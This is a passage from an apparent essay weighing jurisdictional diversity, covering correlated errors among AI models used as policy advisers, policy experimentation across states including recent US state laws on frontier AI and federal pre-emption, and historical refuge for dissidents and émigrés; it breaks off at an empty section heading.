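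These percentages only cover cases where both models are already wrong. To judge a backup, one also needs to know how often the two are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero if the errors are unrelated. If two advisers are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong at the same time in 1% of cases when ρ is zero, 3.3% when it is 0.26 and 4.2% when it is 0.36.

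Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. They found correlations of 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 between models from the same family. Using different families made little difference to the result that matters, which is how often two models both accept a false statement. This happened 9.8% of the time for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for mixed pairs. When the judgements were read another way, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

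The strongest models may be especially hard to diversify. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a test in which models judged which of two answers was better. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a freely downloadable one. A weaker model can therefore be the better backup. If leading models err 5% of the time and a downloadable one 20%, then by the formula above, two leading models would both be wrong about 2.2% of the time, and a mixed pair about 1.6%. But the mixed pair would disagree more often, and somebody would have to work out which model was right.

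When there are many advisers, the important measure is how often they all fail on the same question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. In a test of graduate-level science, every model failed on the same 10 of 79 questions when it had to write its own answer, but there were almost no such failures when the same questions were multiple-choice. Policy advice is usually more like a written answer, so multiple-choice tests may understate this risk.

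In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to classify pairs of sentences, for example by whether one followed from the other. Together, the nine models were worth about two independent votes. In one dataset, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The human annotators' errors also overlapped, but less.

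Other results are more encouraging. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.90 within one group of models across 62 tasks, but a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. Results on Colombian law are mixed. Manrique and colleagues gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet there were only five questions that no model answered correctly, and at least one of those depended on a document the models had not seen.

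On 98% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. Having one right answer among many is less useful for law than for vaccines, because a trial can identify the one vaccine that works, but officials with 15 legal opinions may have no comparable way to find the correct one.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had missed, and found that flaws in the test explained some of these apparent shared errors. A more important limitation is that these studies gave every model identical questions, whereas governments ask about their own circumstances and supply their own documents. Officials can also reject a model's advice, and none of the studies measured the decisions governments made.

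Human review may not remain a separate safeguard, however. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that if an AI authority were far more capable than people, two distinct checks on it would weaken together: holding it to account and being able to overrule it. Both depend on people being able to follow what the system is doing.

Better models also make fewer mistakes, which can make up for greater overlap. Suppose AI advice lowers each government's chance of error from 10% to 2%, but raises the portion of those errors that all governments share from 10% to 50%. Five governments would still all fail together about 1% of the time, but each would be wrong much less often. That is a clear improvement for everyday decisions. People who need a second opinion from abroad would benefit less, because every other government would share half of their own government's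 remaining mistakes.

In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with less than 1% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Many of them may have been unsuitable, but someone whom all the models misjudged would have had nowhere else to apply. Asylum seekers could face the same problem if governments screened claims with similar models.

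### How to tell whether jurisdictions are independent

Governments with different laws can still have the same blind spots, so a count of different laws is poor evidence of independence. Comparing the governments' mistakes would be better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a method for AI models that researchers could adapt. The method takes the cases in which at least one of two models was wrong, counts how often both gave the same wrong answer, and compares the result with what chance would produce.

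Researchers could measure how independent drug regulators' mistakes are by listing approvals that later proved to be mistakes and checking what each regulator had decided. Suppose two regulators reviewed the same 1,000 drugs and each wrongly approved 50. If their errors were independent, they would share two or three mistakes. If they shared 25, each would have missed half of the other's mistakes. Thalidomide would count as evidence of independence, because the United States and East Germany refused a drug that dozens of countries allowed.

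Two regulators may make the same mistake because one copied the other, or because they ran separate tests and both missed a side effect that is very hard to detect. The second regulator is no help as a backup in either case, but more independence would fix only the copying. To identify the cause, researchers would need to know what evidence each regulator had and whether it had waited for the other to decide.

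Comparing governments two at a time can also mislead. Chen proves that, with three or more AI models, the error rates and the correlations between every pair do not determine how often all of them fail together. Researchers have to count joint failures directly, which may require many cases. In one multiple-choice science test of 130 questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong, but the true rate of joint failure could still have been as high as 3%. Governments make far fewer decisions about things like pandemics, so we could learn little from a record without a joint failure.

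Where failures are that rare, how a government makes decisions is probably the best evidence of its independence. It is more likely to be independent if it collects its own data and pays for its own experts. A history of departing from the largest market's rules and accepting the consequences is stronger evidence than a legal right to depart from them. Its officials should also be able to reach a decision without the model or foreign agency they normally consult.

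AI advice is easier to test because governments can give their models questions whose answers experts have already established. Two governments could then check whether their models get the same questions wrong. Checking only that the models agree would not be enough, because in some of the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, as many as 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

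## Experimentation: learning from different rules

In 1932 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a state licence to start an ice business. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. He thought such regulation might well fail, but he wanted Oklahoma to be free to find out, because a state could act as a laboratory, testing new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Lawyers and economists have repeated the comparison ever since. *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007) notes that Supreme Court justices have used it to defend state control of matters from assisted suicide to medical marijuana.

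The comparison supports jurisdictional diversity only if four conditions hold. Jurisdictions must try different rules, people must be able to observe and compare the results, other governments must then adopt what works, and a failed trial must harm only those who tried it. The ice law easily met the last condition, since Oklahomans, not Texans, would have paid for any rise in the price of ice. The first three conditions are harder to meet.

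### Why governments wait for one another

A politician who tries a new policy takes the blame if it fails, but politicians elsewhere can copy it if it succeeds. Each therefore has a reason to let somebody else go first, and if they all wait, nobody learns whether the policy works. Economists call this free-riding, and they usually trace the argument to Susan Rose-Ackerman's *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980). *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf 2002) extends her work with a model in which each government responds to what its neighbour does.

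Suppose a new kind of job training has a 50% chance of working. A working version is worth $100 million to any state that ends up with it, and a trial costs $30 million. A state on its own would run the trial, because the expected gain is $50 million. But if an identical neighbour is already running one, a second trial helps the state only when it succeeds and the neighbour's fails. That happens 25% of the time, so the expected gain is only $25 million and the state waits. Yet the second trial would be worth $50 million to the two states together.

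If a trial succeeds with probability p and costs a fraction k of what success is worth to one state, the second state waits whenever p(1 − p) is less than k. But its trial is still worth running for the two states together if 2p(1 − p) is more than k. The problem grows with the number of governments, because each trial then benefits more people outside the state that runs it.

Governments do try new policies, so free-riding cannot fully explain their behaviour. One reason, Strumpf points out, is that when several untested policies are available, a state learns more by trying a new one than by repeating its neighbour's trial, so the wish to learn from others can itself produce variety. In Cai and Treisman's model, by contrast, separate governments all pick the most promising trial and duplicate one another's work. Theory alone does not settle which outcome is more common.

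### Trials that are too different to share

Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, ask which policies separate governments would choose to try. In their model, two states have different tastes, for example about how far a health reform should rely on markets. Each state picks a version of the policy and decides whether to pay for a trial. Both then see the results, and each adopts either its own version or its neighbour's. A state's payoff is:

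payoff = S − c(d) − k

Here S is 1 if the version the state adopts has succeeded in a trial, and 0 otherwise. The term c(d) is the state's loss from living with a policy at distance d from its favourite, and k is the cost of a trial, which a state pays only if it runs one.

In the job training example, versions of the scheme can be placed on a scale from wholly public to wholly private. The two states' favourites are 8 points apart. A version 10 points from a state's favourite costs it $20 million, and the cost rises with the square of the distance. If the states cooperated, each would try a version 2 points closer to the other's favourite, leaving their trials 4 points apart, so that either could readily use the other's success.

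Left to themselves, the two states do the reverse, each moving 2.25 points away from the other, so their trials are 12.5 points apart. If both states tried their favourites, each would be tempted to skip its own trial and wait for the other's result. By choosing a version its neighbour dislikes, a state pushes the neighbour to run a trial too. Both would be better off if they could agree to stop doing this.

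The model also implies that very similar states are not ideal partners. If the two had identical tastes, one would run a trial and the other would wait. In this example, their combined payoff is highest when their favourite policies are 10 points apart, because neither gains by waiting and each can still use the other's success. It is hard to think of a government that deliberately chose an awkward policy to deter imitators, so the prediction about divergence deserves some caution. It is more certain that states with very different tastes get little from each other's trials.

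Callander and Harstad's remedy is a central government that lets states run their trials and afterwards imposes one of the resulting policies on everyone. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) quotes Callander calling this a "clumsy central government". The states compete to have their own policy chosen, which gives them a reason to run trials and to pick versions that others could accept. The effect is strongest when trials usually fail. When trials usually succeed, the prospect of a common rule can discourage a state from running them, because the state may have to give up a policy that works. The common rule will also suit some states badly.

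At the global level, this is an argument for writing treaties after countries have tried different rules. But a treaty that binds every country to the rule that worked best also ends the comparison, so nobody would find out if circumstances later made another rule better.

### Comparing results and copying them

In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed about 400 fast-food restaurants in the two states and found no sign that the increase had reduced employment. David Neumark and William Wascher then examined payroll records and found that it had. The comparison was unusually clean, because there were similar businesses on both sides of the border and any effect should have appeared within months, yet economists argued over it for years. Policies that work slowly, or that states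 adopt because they already differ, are harder to judge.

Even when the results are clear, other governments may not act on them, but there is evidence that some do. The political scientist Craig Volden studied the Children's Health Insurance Program, which covers children in poorer families, and found that states tended to copy those that had reduced the number of uninsured children. As Callander and Harstad stress, the copying was mostly between similar states. They also cite an estimate by Buera and colleagues that learning from similar countries explains most of the worldwide move towards market policies in the late twentieth century.

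Other evidence suggests that governments often learn little from experiments. Strumpf recounts that ten states copied a 1931 California trade law word for word, including two serious typing errors, so their legislators can hardly have studied it closely. Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim examined more than 700 state policies and found that states mostly followed their neighbours in the second half of the twentieth century, but since about 2000 have mostly followed states with similar politics. DellaVigna, Kim and Elizabeth Linos studied 73 trials of changes to American cities' letters and other messages to residents. The cities went on to use the new version in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence did little to predict which ones. These cities had run the trials themselves, so a government that only reads about another government's trial is probably even less likely to act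 on it.

Jurisdictions therefore do copy one another's successes, but not reliably. A successful trial in one jurisdiction gives others a new option, and some will adopt it late or not at all.

### Trials run by a central government

A central government can also try different rules in different places, which weakens the case for having separate governments. Cai and Treisman give examples from dictatorships and democracies. In the 1970s Eduard Shevardnadze, who ran Soviet Georgia, got permission to try Hungarian methods of farm management. Output rose so much that the Soviet government adopted the arrangement as a national model in 1982. In Britain, a 2003 survey found well over 100 local pilot schemes in five years, including payments in 15 areas to keep young people in school. The survey included a warning that the government might run out of untouched places for new trials.

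Trials run by a central government can have advantages. British officials could pick sites that allowed a fair comparison, whereas American states volunteer, and those that do may differ from the rest. A central government also has less reason to wait for others to experiment, because it answers to voters in many districts who would all benefit from a discovery.

But that same electoral incentive can distort the choice of trials. In Cai and Treisman's model, candidates for national office need to win only a majority of districts, so they can promise risky trials in districts they expect to lose. Their supporters then learn from the results without bearing the risk. Separate governments in the model usually run too few trials, and a central government usually runs too many. Strumpf had assumed that a central government would set one rule everywhere, partly because regions assigned the worst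 trials would resist. The British pilots show that such resistance does not always prevent trials.

China has used central trials on the largest scale. Local officials develop their own models and national leaders decide which ones to spread, a method the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann calls "point-to-surface". The economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang studied 633 of these trials that central ministries began between 1980 and 2020. In more than 80% of them, the sites were more economically developed than the places left out. Local politicians who hoped for promotion also put extra money and effort into their trials, which the rest of the country could not match later. National leaders did not fully account for either advantage when they judged the results, so they could overestimate how well a policy would work elsewhere.

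A ruler also cannot learn from trials that a ban prevents. In 1978 farmers in the village of Xiaogang secretly divided their collective's land among their households, although national policy prohibited it. Harvests rose, and sympathetic provincial officials protected the farmers and similar arrangements elsewhere. Within a few years household farming was national policy. This was one of the most valuable trials in modern Chinese history, and it could easily have ended with the farmers' arrest.

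Separate jurisdictions are most useful for testing rules that a central government would not consider, including rules that reduce its own power. They are less useful for questions a central government sincerely wants answered, such as which anti-smoking campaign works best. A well-run national programme can produce better evidence on those questions than 50 states acting separately.

### Three state laws on advanced AI

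Many such trials now concern artificial intelligence. Wu's *Techno-Federalism* compares the United States, where the states lead and the federal government has a limited role, with China, where authority is more centralised but local governments do much of the experimenting. Wu thinks the two systems have become partly alike because of the technology industry, which regulates itself alongside both levels of government and exploits differences between places to advance its interests. If so, a rule may spread because it suits companies, and its spread would then be weak evidence that it protects anyone.

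Three American states have passed broadly similar laws on the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The reporting deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

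The same few companies do business in all three states, so this is not a clean natural experiment. A developer that has to notify New York within 72 hours can send California the same report on the same day. California's 15-day deadline then has little effect on what the developer does, and there is no separate group of companies under the slower rule to compare with. Companies may end up following the strictest law on each point everywhere, as some do with European rules.

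Officials could still compare what a developer reported after three days with what it knew after fifteen. If early reports were often wrong about the cause, New York could ask for a short notice first and a full account later. California's reports from 2026 also show what companies did before the faster deadline existed, though AI changes so quickly that a difference between 2026 and 2027 could have several explanations.

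Illinois's audits could show California and New York what their own laws miss. An Illinois auditor might find an incident that a developer should have reported to one of those states but did not. The state could not easily discover this itself, because a law that relies on companies to report their own incidents produces no record of the ones they leave out. For the other states to learn from the audits, Illinois would have to share what its auditors find.

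It will be much harder to tell whether any of these laws prevents accidents. Suppose serious incidents occur at random, and a stricter rule cuts the average from four a year to two. A year under the stricter rule would still have about a 27% chance of having at least as many incidents as a year under the looser one. A good reporting law may also increase the number of reported incidents at first, because companies disclose incidents they would once have hidden.

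States can learn faster from laws on common and visible harms. In August 2026 Minnesota began banning AI tools that turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images, with a penalty of $500,000 for each violation. Victims can often recognise themselves and complain, so other states may soon have a good idea of whether the ban works. A law also has to operate long enough to produce results. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, postponed its start until the end of June 2026, and repealed it by mid-July, so other states learned about the politics of passing such a law but almost nothing about its effects.

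Brandeis's promise of no risk to the rest of the country doesn't fit these AI laws well, because developers usually build one model for the whole country or the whole world. If California's rules lead a company to drop a useful feature, people in Ohio may lose it too. They are also exposed to any dangerous model that California's rules fail to stop. States might also loosen their rules to attract AI companies, at the expense of people elsewhere.

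### The dispute over federal pre-emption

Those effects on other states are the best argument for a single national rule. Congress can override state laws, a power called pre-emption, and supporters have repeatedly tried to persuade it to do so for AI. In 2025 the Senate rejected one attempt by 99 votes to 1 (MacKenzie, *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*). That December, Republican leaders gave up on adding a similar measure to the annual defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

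President Trump then turned to the courts, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. State of AI explains that the order does not itself nullify those laws, so they stay in force unless a judge blocks them. Loyola University Chicago's *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* calls a uniform national framework a sensible goal but considers the order premature, because state laws are currently the only enforceable protection against dangers such as catastrophic misuse. Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were regulating AI more and more.

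The Justice Department also filed in support of Elon Musk's company xAI when it sued over the Minnesota ban, as Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The case concerns free speech, not pre-emption. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that in September 2026 the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the ban became law to sue. xAI has appealed.

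The most developed compromise in Congress is a draft bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". One safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

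If a ban of this kind became law in 2027, it would probably stop at least some of the three states' requirements, and it could end Illinois's audits before the first one took place. In Callander and Harstad's model, the central government waits for the results of local trials before it chooses a policy, whereas this bill would set a national rule before most of the results were available. In its favour, the national rule would include its own disclosure requirements, and the states could legislate again after three years.

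By September 2026 Congress still had no consensus, and Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The Democrats then won both chambers in November. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive when the party takes over in January, though a national standard is possible. The states can keep experimenting for now, but their laws could still face court challenges or a new attempt at pre-emption.

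### Disasters that end the trial

Governments learned from thalidomide because regulators could still withdraw the drug and change the rules. Some disasters would leave nobody able to do that. Lerner cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its future. If one jurisdiction's lax rule caused such a disaster, no other jurisdiction would be left that could adopt a better one.

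A good record is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose 20 governments each allow a dangerous kind of research for ten years without a disaster. By the usual statistical standard, that record would still be consistent with an annual risk of 1.5% in each country. If the risk were that high, the chance of at least one disaster in the next ten years would be about 95%. And if a single disaster would have killed everyone, nobody would be alive to examine a bad record, so anyone examining the record would find it clean however large the risk had been.

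Governments can still learn from near misses, small accidents, and controlled tests. For example, a laboratory leak that infects three people may show every country that a safety procedure does not work. Such evidence helps only if the small accident has the same causes as a large one would, and someone has to judge whether it does before a large one happens.

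## Refuge: places to which people and ideas can leave

A better rule abroad helps people only if their own government copies it or they can move to where it applies. To move, they need a refuge they can reach and survive in. In the first volume of *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776), Edward Gibbon explained the value of a refuge by describing people who had none.

Gibbon wrote that the Roman world was "a safe and dreary prison" for an emperor's enemies. The emperor could banish a man to a rocky island or the frozen bank of the Danube without posting guards, because the exile could not hope to cross the empire unnoticed. Beyond the frontier were deserts, hostile tribes whose language he did not speak, and dependent kings who would gladly hand him over to please the emperor. In the divided Europe of Gibbon's day, such a man could cross a nearby border and find safety,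 a new career, "the freedom of complaint, and perhaps the means of revenge".

A refuge has to meet four conditions. People must be able to leave, another jurisdiction must admit them, and that jurisdiction must be able to resist pressure to hand them back. The people and ideas it saves must also be able to influence the rest of the world later, or the refuge will protect a few people without correcting the failure elsewhere.

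Gibbon exaggerated Rome's reach somewhat, since the Parthian empire, Rome's rival in the east, sheltered a man who claimed to be the emperor Nero. But Parthia reluctantly gave him up around AD 88. A fugitive with only one possible refuge depends entirely on that government's willingness to resist pressure to hand him over.

Having more jurisdictions improves a dissident's chance of being admitted and protected abroad, but not her chance of getting out. Suppose she has a 50% chance of escaping her country, and each foreign country independently has a 10% chance of both admitting and protecting her. With one foreign country, her chance of reaching safety is 5%. With 20 countries to try, it is 44%. Adding more countries cannot raise it above 50%, because the government she is fleeing controls whether she can leave.

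### Ideas that escape without their authors

An idea can find refuge even if its author stays at home. The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences* (1742), argued that learning does best among neighbouring independent states that trade and deal with one another. One of his reasons was that a ruler of a large country can oppress one province without the others noticing, and each province is afraid to rebel because it does not know what the rest will do.

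Hume put more weight on how political division limits intellectual authority. Rival nations do not readily accept one another's opinions, so a fashionable theory has to satisfy critics who have no reason to defer to it. Foreigners found the weak points in Descartes's philosophy after the French had embraced it, and they also gave Newton's theory its hardest tests. China was one empire with one language and one law, so the authority of Confucius spread throughout the country and later generations did not dare to dispute it.

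Galileo's last book shows how an idea can find refuge abroad. The Roman Inquisition forced him to recant in 1633 and confined him to his house near Florence. He never left Italy, but in 1638 a publisher in Leiden, in the Dutch Republic, printed his *Two New Sciences*, which became one of the foundations of modern physics.

### What leaving does to the country left behind

The economist Albert Hirschman traced the old hope that people's freedom to leave would restrain their rulers in *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978). Montesquieu and Adam Smith thought that merchants who could move their wealth abroad were harder to tax arbitrarily. The French statesman Turgot hoped in 1778 that asylum in America would "oblige the European Governments to be just and enlightened". Hirschman noted that this mobility can also do harm, because people can move their money abroad to escape reforms that their country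 needs.

Hirschman's own theory gives another reason for doubt. Discontented people can leave ("exit") or complain and protest ("voice"), and if leaving is easy, fewer stay to protest. *Exit, Voice, and the Lessons from the Cuban Case* (Hoffmann, 2004) quotes his remark that Latin America's generous tradition of asylum was almost a "conspiracy in restraint of voice", because rulers used it to get rid of their critics. *Controlling Voice and Loyalty* (Larratt‐Smith and Leon, 2025) traces similar calculations from colonial times to the present. Governments in the region have wanted to lose their dissenters but have also feared hostile communities of exiles.

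East Germany is the main exception. It built the Berlin Wall in 1961, after more than 2.5 million people had left. When Hungary opened its border in 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans fled through it, and the protests at home grew. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993), Hirschman concluded that flight and protest together had brought down the regime.

Cuba's government survived a similar crisis. After a riot in Havana in August 1994, it stopped preventing people from leaving, and more than 30,000 Cubans set out on rafts and small boats. Hoffmann argues that the government survived because it still decided when and how people could go, a power the East German government had lost. He adds that exiles can gain a voice abroad, as Cubans did in American politics. However, the money they sent home helped the Cuban government through the 1990s. A refuge can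 save the people who reach it without helping those who stay behind, and it can even help their rulers stay in power.

### Could a world state offer more freedom to move?

In an essay for the Cato Institute, Ilya Somin objects that nobody could leave a world government. His objection rests on the value of "foot voting", which means choosing a government by moving to its territory. He argues that a single ballot almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues. People who move get the government they chose, which gives them a reason to choose carefully.

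Somin concedes that a world state might increase foot voting by abolishing national border controls. People could then move freely between regions, which might still have different laws on many subjects. But he argues that many governments restrict movement even within their own territory, and that countries can lower their barriers by agreement without the risk of a world state.

The concession deserves more weight than he gives it. The United Nations estimated that 304 million people, under 4% of the world's population, lived outside their country of birth in 2024. Gallup surveys suggest that about 900 million adults would like to emigrate permanently. For someone in a poor, badly governed country who cannot get a visa anywhere, a world state with open internal borders could offer more choice than 195 countries do now.

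But this freedom would protect people only from bad regional governments. A journalist whom the central authority wanted to silence could move from Lagos to Lima and face the same police. The authority could also restrict movement later, as the Soviet Union did with internal passports.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt, another refugee from Nazi Germany, warned of this danger in an interview that Lee discusses in *The Real Promise of Federalism*. She said "there would be no escape" from a world government's global police force, at least until that government collapsed. But she didn't favor state sovereignty either, because she thought it encouraged war. She hoped for a federation whose members would check one another, with no sovereign above them.

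### Did Europe's divisions protect its thinkers?

Several historians have turned Gibbon's and Hume's observations into an explanation of why modern science and industry began in Europe. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Joel Mokyr argues that between about 1500 and 1700 Europe was politically divided but had a shared intellectual life. Scholars in different countries read the same books and wrote to one another, and rulers competed to employ famous scholars. A thinker in trouble could often move to another country. Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* in Paris after fleeing England in 1640, then returned to London when the book offended both the exiled royalists and the French clergy.

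In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Walter Scheidel argues more broadly that Europe's failure to rebuild an empire like Rome's made modern economic growth possible, because it preserved competition between states and also between rulers, churches and cities. Rome ruled about four-fifths of Europe's population at its height, and no later state came close.

Unorthodox thinkers in imperial China had fewer places to go. In 1602 officials arrested the philosopher Li Zhi for his writings, and he killed himself in prison. In the 1770s and 1780s the Qianlong emperor's officials searched the whole country for disloyal books and suppressed perhaps 3,000 works. In the centuries before China's unification in 221 BC, by contrast, scholars travelled between rival courts, and most of the classical schools of Chinese philosophy took shape.

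In *The Literary Inquisition* (2015), Mark Koyama and Melanie Meng Xue compared Chinese districts where the authorities had prosecuted writers with similar districts where they had not. After a prosecution, fewer people took the civil service examinations. In the early twentieth century, literacy was still two to four percentage points lower in the affected districts.

Fabio Blasutto and David de la Croix (2023) studied books by members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. They estimate that Catholic censorship reduced their measure of the average scholar's output by about 30%. They attribute roughly half of the loss to censorship keeping books from readers, and the rest to able people choosing safer subjects. Italy had many states then, but the Church's list of forbidden books applied in nearly all of them. Hume made the same point about the medieval Church, which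 he called "one large state within itself".

De la Croix and other colleagues have also traced thousands of European scholars who worked between 1000 and 1800. Better scholars moved farther and gathered at better universities. This supports Mokyr's idea of a single market for scholars, though most of these scholars were probably looking for a good post rather than fleeing a censor. The three studies make it likely that suppression did lasting damage and that European scholars could move. None of them measures how many persecuted thinkers survived because they could cross a border.

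Competing churches gave dissenters somewhere to run, but their division also produced some of the persecution, because each church had a motive to prove its orthodoxy. The theologian Michael Servetus escaped from a Catholic prison in France in 1553, and Protestant Geneva burned him later that year. Giordano Bruno spent years moving between Catholic and Protestant cities before Venice arrested him in 1592 and handed him over to Rome, which burned him in 1600.

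Division is also not enough by itself. India had many rival states for much of its history without producing an industrial revolution. Gibbon, Hume and Mokyr all stress that Europe's states were closely connected. Hume also warned that whatever depends on a few people is largely a matter of chance. This thesis depends on a fairly small number of thinkers in two regions, so it may fit the evidence well and still be wrong.

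The most serious objection is that a divided Europe fought deadly wars. The Thirty Years' War (1618-48) killed several million people, and the population of the German lands fell by perhaps a fifth. Descartes could write safely in Holland during those years, but that did not help villagers in Saxony. In *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018), Chiu Yu Ko, Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng argue that unity allowed China to tax its people less and grow faster in peacetime, but also made it more vulnerable to occasional disasters. The Taiping rebellion of 1850-64 killed at least 20 million people inside a single empire, so a large state does not guarantee peace either.

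If the thesis is right, Europe's intellectual gains eventually reached most of the world, but the wars mainly harmed people who never saw those gains, so it is hard to treat early modern Europe as a model to copy. Its history is better evidence that refuge works than that the benefits justified the wars.

### The chemists who left Germany

The Nazi government dismissed more than 1,000 academics in 1933 and 1934, mostly because they were Jewish or had Jewish ancestors. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), by Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger, measured what American chemistry gained from those who came to the United States.

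The researchers sorted American patents from 1920 to 1970 into narrow research fields. They then compared the émigrés' fields with those of other German chemists, before and after 1933. General growth in American chemistry should have raised patenting in both groups. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others. This figure excludes the émigrés' own patents, so the increase came from other inventors.

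Because the émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to boom anyway, the researchers also made an estimate based on the fields of all the chemists the Nazis had dismissed, wherever they went afterwards. The Nazis chose whom to dismiss by ancestry and politics, not by the prospects of American research. This estimate was even larger. Most of the growth came from inventors who were new to these fields, not from greater output by those already there.

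Some of the newcomers would presumably have invented something else, so the net gain in American invention was probably smaller than the 31% rise in these fields' patents. Even so, knowledge expelled by one government spread through another country's industry for decades, which is unusually good evidence for the fourth condition.

### Evian and the St. Louis

The US Immigration Act of 1924 limited how many people could come from each country, but it exempted university teachers. Most other refugees, such as a Jewish shopkeeper from Berlin, had to wait for a place in the quota.

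In July 1938, delegates from 32 countries met in the French town of Evian, at President Roosevelt's invitation, to discuss refugees from Germany and Austria. Most expressed sympathy but said their countries could do little more. Australia's delegate said that his country had no racial problem and was "not desirous of importing one". Only the Dominican Republic offered to accept large numbers, up to 100,000, but fewer than 1,000 people settled there.

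Thirty-two separate governments gave so little protection because they shared many reasons to refuse. Unemployment was high and antisemitism was widespread. Each also feared that if it admitted refugees first, the others would leave the whole task to it. Some worried that a generous response would encourage Poland and Romania to expel their Jews too. The Swiss government wanted an easy way to identify Jewish travellers at the border, and after talks with it, Germany began stamping their passports with a red J that October.

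In May 1939 the German liner St. Louis left Hamburg for Havana with 937 passengers, nearly all of them Jewish refugees. Cuba let 28 of them land, and the United States and Canada would not take the rest. The ship returned to Europe, where four countries agreed to admit the passengers. Britain took 288, and almost all of them survived the war. France, Belgium and the Netherlands took 620, but Germany invaded all three within a year. Those countries could not protect the refugees they had admitted, and 254 of the 620 died in the Holocaust.

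About 282,000 Jews had left Germany by September 1939, and another 117,000 had left Austria after Germany annexed it. Shanghai, where foreign powers and Chinese authorities shared control, let refugees land without a visa, and up to 20,000 went there. A single exception to a common policy could therefore save many people, though far fewer than needed help.

*Hannah Arendt on Statelessness and the Refugee Problem*, an extract from *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (Arendt, 1951), describes what happened when governments took citizenship away from whole groups. Asylum still worked in some individual cases, but it could not cope with hundreds of thousands of people whom no state would claim, and internment camps became the usual answer. In another passage from the book, reproduced on the website For Work / Against Work, Arendt wrote that losing one's home could amount to expulsion from humanity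 only "with a completely organized humanity". That could happen even without a world government, because if every habitable place belongs to a state that may refuse entry, many independent states can leave a person as trapped as Gibbon's Roman.

The law has improved since then. The Refugee Convention of 1951 forbids governments to send refugees back to a country where they face persecution, but it does not require any government to help them arrive. Kant's proposal was also limited. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the "universal hospitality" he thought everyone was owed gave strangers a right to visit but not to settle.

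### Governments that pursue exiles

Freedom House, an American research and advocacy group, recorded 1,219 cases between 2014 and 2024 in which a government used physical means against its exiles, such as murder, abduction, detention or forced return. It attributed them to 48 governments acting in 103 countries, with China responsible for about a fifth. The true number is certainly higher, because the group counts only publicly known cases. Still, these cases involve a small minority of the many millions of refugees and exiles. Threats against relatives at home are probably much more common, and can silence exiles without the government sending anyone abroad.

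When exiles are forced home, the host country's own officials often deport them under pressure from the government they fled. In February 2025 Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men, members of a mostly Muslim minority, to China after holding them for more than ten years. Reuters reported that the United States, Canada and other countries had offered to take them, but that Thailand feared angering China.

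### What AI does to the four conditions

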